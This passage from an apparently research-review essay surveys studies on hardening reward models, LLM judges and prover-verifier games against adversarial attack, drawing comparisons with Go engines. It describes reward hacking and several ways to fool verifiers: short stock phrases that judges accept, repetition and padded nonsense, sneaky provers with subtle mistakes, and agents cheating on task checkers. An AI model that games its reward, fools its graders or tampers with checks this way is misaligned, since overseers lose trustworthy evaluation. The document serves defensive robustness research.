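Here $R_1$ is the target's score and $R_2$ the second model's. The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for ordinary responses to the same prompt, and $C$ ensures that a response below the threshold always earns less than one above it. If $\lambda$ is 10 and the threshold is 0, a response that the target scores at 1 and the second model at −2 earns 21, while a response that both score at 1 earns −9. The attacker therefore learns to write text that the target scores highly and the second model scores very low.

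Human annotators judged 50 samples per method. An attack counted as a success if the target preferred the attacker's response and the annotators preferred the alternative. The trained attacker succeeded in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases against the three models. Swapping words for synonyms succeeded in 13% to 20% of cases. Ordinary training against the reward model, run for three times the best number of steps, succeeded in 18% to 24%.

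The weaknesses were superficial and differed between models. For example, one model overrated repetition and another overrated long responses with nonsense in the middle. The attacks transferred only weakly between models or not at all. Independently trained Go engines, by contrast, all misjudged rings. If this pattern holds for verifiers in general, a second verifier of a different design would catch more than a second Go engine does, though an attacker trained against both might still find errors they share.

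### Hardening against a fixed list of attacks

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, accidentally discovered a weakness in a language-model judge. They were training another language model on questions with known answers, and the judge compared each response with the reference answer and replied yes or no. The training collapsed when the model stopped solving problems and wrote only short stock phrases that typically introduce a solution, which the judge kept accepting.

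The researchers then collected ten such empty responses, including single punctuation marks, and tried them on a range of judges with five sets of questions. A correct judge would accept none of them. Averaged over all the responses and question sets, Qwen2.5-72B, the judge from the failed run, accepted 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

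To harden a judge, the team took 20,000 questions from an existing training set, had a model answer them, and kept only the first sentence of each answer. They labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 graded answers. They did a single round of hardening and used no prover. They also report results for two other judges built from the same 7-billion-parameter model, so the effect of the fragments can be separated from that of ordinary training.

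| Judge | Extra training | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | the same, plus 20,000 fragments | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training in grading. Adding the fragments removed most of the remaining problem, and Master-RM-7B, the judge trained with them, still agreed with human graders about as well as the version trained without them.

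None of the ten test responses appeared in the training data, but several closely resemble fragments that did. The test therefore shows that the repair works beyond the exact examples used in training, as did the repair made by seeding KataGo's training with ring positions. It doesn't show what a model would learn to write if it were trained against Master-RM-7B, and the original weakness was discovered through this kind of training. Zhao and colleagues conclude that their judges are safe to use in training, but their evidence does not establish this.

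Their own results suggest that the hand-made list of ten is far from complete. They searched automatically for phrases similar in meaning to the known ones, and GPT-4o accepted one of these in 16.1% of cases on a set of school maths problems. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) extends the search to control tokens, the special symbols that structure a model's input, looking for sequences that flip a judge's yes-or-no decision.

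Two other findings resemble the Go results. Among the Qwen models that grade competently, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters accepted the fewest empty responses, and the largest accepted many more. Greater strength thus didn't make the judges safer, just as the Go networks became easier to exploit while they improved. Repeated judging didn't help reliably either. When the judges reasoned before answering and the final verdict was the majority of five, the average acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter model but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

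Removing the question from the judge's input, leaving only the response and the reference answer, worked much better on maths. It cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on the school problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general questions. This kind of fix limits what the judge sees instead of teaching it about attacks, and it requires a reference answer, which a verifier of new arguments doesn't have.

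### Searching for errors in the finished model

Attacks that adapt to a defence test it harder than fixed ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adaptive attacks fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences of language models. Many studies of language-model judges don't include such tests, and *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), which assesses how robust judges are, leaves attackers who know the defence to future work.

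Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, took a step in this direction. They trained reward models on responses with small alterations, such as misspelled or replaced words, or an unrelated sentence in the middle. Training penalised the model whenever an altered response scored higher than the original. If $s$ is the score, $y$ the original and $y'$ the altered text, the penalty is proportional to

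$$\max(0,\; s(y')-s(y))^2$$

so a model that scores the altered text lower, or equally, pays nothing.

They then attacked each finished model with a search that used the model's own scores. For word and character changes, the search started from a response that people had rejected and tried to raise its score above that of the preferred response. At each of up to 512 steps, it generated 256 altered versions and continued from the best 16. The search could therefore try about 131,000 versions of a single response, whereas the training examples were altered in only one step. Tamber and colleagues also show that smaller search budgets can make a model look more robust than it is.

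Training on one type of alteration often gave little protection against the others. For example, training on replaced words did not protect well against inserted sentences. Training on several types together gave strong robustness, sometimes stronger than training only on the type used in the attack. This is some of the best evidence so far that the variety of training examples matters more than their number, a question the Go experiments did not test.

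The attack is more adaptive than Zhao and colleagues' fixed list, but it only edits existing text. A trained prover can write a new argument with a new mistake, and a model that ignores misspellings and stray sentences may still miss a plausible but wrong step. Tamber and colleagues partly addressed this by training language models on rewards from the hardened reward models, and they report less reward hacking and better-behaved models.

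### Training a new attacker after each repair

Bukharin and colleagues used a procedure similar to the nine rounds of attack and defence in Go. After an attack, they added about 1,000 pairs of responses to the reward model's training data, with the ordinary response in each pair marked as better than the attacker's. They then trained a new reward model from scratch on the enlarged data and attacked that model. They stopped after two rounds, when the attack no longer succeeded.

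A new prover attacked the finished reward model and failed. This is a much stronger result than withstanding a list of old attacks, but several details limit it.

The team hardened reward models with 8 billion parameters. The attack's success rates of 79% to 100% were measured on three much larger published models, which the team attacked but did not harden. In a simulation that used a larger reward model as the ground truth, the attack had succeeded against an unhardened 8-billion-parameter model in all 128 test cases, so the small models were vulnerable before hardening.

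Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, decided which attacks on the hardened models counted as successes. On the three large models it had counted somewhat fewer successes than the human annotators, and a different judge, Llama 405B, had counted only 24% of attacks as successes where the annotators counted 83%. An attack that fools the judge as well as the reward model counts as a failure. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of the attacker. It looks for responses on which two reward models disagree, so it can't find an error that both make.

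The team also stopped at the first failed attack. The Go researchers might have declared success in round 5 under the same rule, although a later adversary beat that round's victim. One failed attack is weak evidence that the next would fail too, especially when the failed attack used the same method and starting point as the attacks that produced the training data.

As a partial check, the team used the hardened reward models to train language models. A language model trained this way kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained with an ordinary reward model. This tests the reward model against a different kind of optimiser, one that is not trained specifically to fool it but will do so if that is the easiest way to earn reward. The result shows that hardening delays this failure, but not how long a prover optimised harder to fool the reward model would need.

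About 1,000 attack examples per round gave the best results, and larger amounts made the trained language models worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect this is because the attacker's responses are too similar to each other.

Finding attacks also took most of the compute, as it did in Go. The team's figures imply that each attacker took 192 hours on Nvidia A100 chips and each new reward model took 32, a ratio of 6 to 1, compared with about 18 to 1 in the nine rounds in Go.

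### Provers and verifiers trained in turn

The most direct counterpart of iterated adversarial training is the prover-verifier game. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied it to worked solutions to school maths problems, using models from the GPT-4 family.

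One language model plays two kinds of prover, depending on its instructions. A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that do. A program compares the final answer with the known one, so the verifier always gets a reliable label afterwards. Each round has two steps:

1. Train a verifier, from the same starting weights every time, on a mixture of solutions from all the provers so far, half of them correct.
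2. Train a prover, also from its original weights, against this frozen verifier.

Only the mixture of solutions changes between rounds. The reward is based on comparing several solutions to the same problem. Suppose the sneaky prover writes four, and the verifier's scores, minus their average, are 3, 1, 0 and −4. If the solution that scored 3 is wrong, it gets a reward of 3. If the one that scored 1 is correct, it gets −1, because the sneaky prover is supposed to write wrong solutions. The other two are no more convincing than average, so each gets −1 whether or not it is correct.

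Kirchner and colleagues prove that, when the verifier commits first and the prover then plays its best reply, the game is in equilibrium exactly when the verifier accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects every incorrect one. The proof assumes a prover that can write any solution. As with KataGo's self-play, nothing guarantees that training reaches an equilibrium.

The researchers tested the finished verifiers by training three groups of new provers that were only sneaky. The first group used the reward above. The second received the verifier's score for wrong solutions and a fixed penalty for correct ones. The third received the verifier's score for every solution, right or wrong. An attack from the first two groups counted as successful if 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and the verifier scored these as highly as the helpful prover's correct solutions. An attack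 from the third group counted as successful if the prover's accuracy fell below 20%.

Robustness was therefore measured by the number of training steps before an attack succeeded, rather than by an error rate. This measure resembles training-compute robustness in Go and has the same limits.

The attacks generally took longer over the five rounds. After one round of hardening, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers that had used a hundredth of the prover's pre-training compute. Verifiers a tenth of that size remained exploitable until round 4. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings.

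These results go beyond anything achieved in Go, but they depended on the type of training. With the fixed-penalty reward, the number of steps the sneaky prover needed to succeed fell between rounds 1 and 3 and rose only from round 5. When the researchers instead hardened verifiers against provers rewarded with the plain score, then attacked them using the other rewards, robustness increased in only some cases. Some verifiers withstood new versions of the attack they had trained on, but they did not always withstand different attacks.

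Kirchner and colleagues also say their tests are far from complete. Every prover had a mild penalty for departing from its original writing style. This makes the wrong solutions read like normal ones, but it may keep the provers from finding stranger inputs, such as those in the work on judges. The problems were easy, and all of them had standard solutions and an answer key.

The answer key matters because the wrong solutions became subtler. Early ones often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound except for one small flaw, such as a sentence translated into the wrong equation. Human contractors, who had only 45 seconds per solution, became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's work as the rounds went on. The finding about contractors comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws, so it is only suggestive. But if hardening teaches provers to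 make mistakes that people miss, a developer who relies on human labels will find each new round of attacks harder to label.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, ran a variant with small open models on similar problems. In the original game, training the prover to be checkable made it less accurate, so they had one model solve the problem and a separate translator rewrite the solution for the verifier to check. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time on new problems, and accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a prover trained in roughly the original way.

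A sneaky translator, trained from its original weights each round, tried to produce convincing proofs of wrong answers. After the verifier had been hardened for one round, the translator needed more steps to find such proofs than in the first round, but it still found them. Kirchner and colleagues got a different result with larger verifiers, perhaps because the verifier here had only 1.5 billion parameters, against 7 billion for the translator.

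### Starting points and budgets

The table shows what each finished verifier had to withstand.

| Study | Rounds | Attack on the hardened verifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 1 | ten fixed responses, none of them in the training data | 0.1% accepted on average |
| Tamber and colleagues | 1 | new search against each model, mostly with known types of alteration | weak protection from single methods, strong from combined ones |
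| Bukharin and colleagues | 2 | new prover, same training method | no longer succeeds |
| Kirchner and colleagues | 5 | new provers, three kinds of reward | takes longer, and fails within 8,000 steps against some verifiers |
| Kim and Lee | 2 | new prover, same training method | succeeds, but takes longer |

In the last three studies, each new attacker appears to have started from a general language model, so these experiments measure how hard it is to find a weakness from scratch. The Go adversaries that beat hardened networks at high search already had the ring attack to start from. The equivalent attack on a verifier would take the sneaky prover from an earlier round, which already writes convincing wrong solutions, and continue training it against the hardened verifier. None of the three studies reports such an attack.

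The length of training also matters because the original Go adversary took a long time to find its winning strategy. If training stops at 8,000 steps, a verifier with no remaining weakness looks the same as one whose weakness takes 10,000 steps to find.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a "Hacker" model to exploit a frozen reward model and an "Auditor" to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal values. A Hacker that had learned to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic (more inclined to flatter and agree with the user), though it was not rewarded for this. An Auditor trained in one area helped to suppress exploits in others. This transfer is encouraging, since KataGo's defences carried over poorly even between rings of different shapes, but it does not show whether an Auditor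 can catch exploits designed to get past it.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) tests whether checks hardened using weaker models can resist cheating by stronger ones. The checks, which are not necessarily learned models, decide whether an AI agent has completed a computer task. Part of the defence is that the checker runs in a separate workspace and receives only the expected output files, so the agent can't tamper with it. The researchers tested the hardened checks with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On three benchmarks, hardening reduced these models' success at cheating, including when they had hints or knew about the verifier, and they could still complete most tasks honestly. The Go experiments did not test attackers stronger than any model involved in the hardening. However, the attackers in this paper seem to have been finished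 models working from instructions, without training against the hardened checks.

A more demanding test would need little compute compared with the Go work. Bukharin and colleagues used 192 A100 hours per attacker, so training ten new attackers against one hardened reward model would take 1,920 hours, or 80 days on a single A100. Some attackers could start from earlier successful ones and others from scratch. Different second reward models could guide them, and people could judge a sample of the results.
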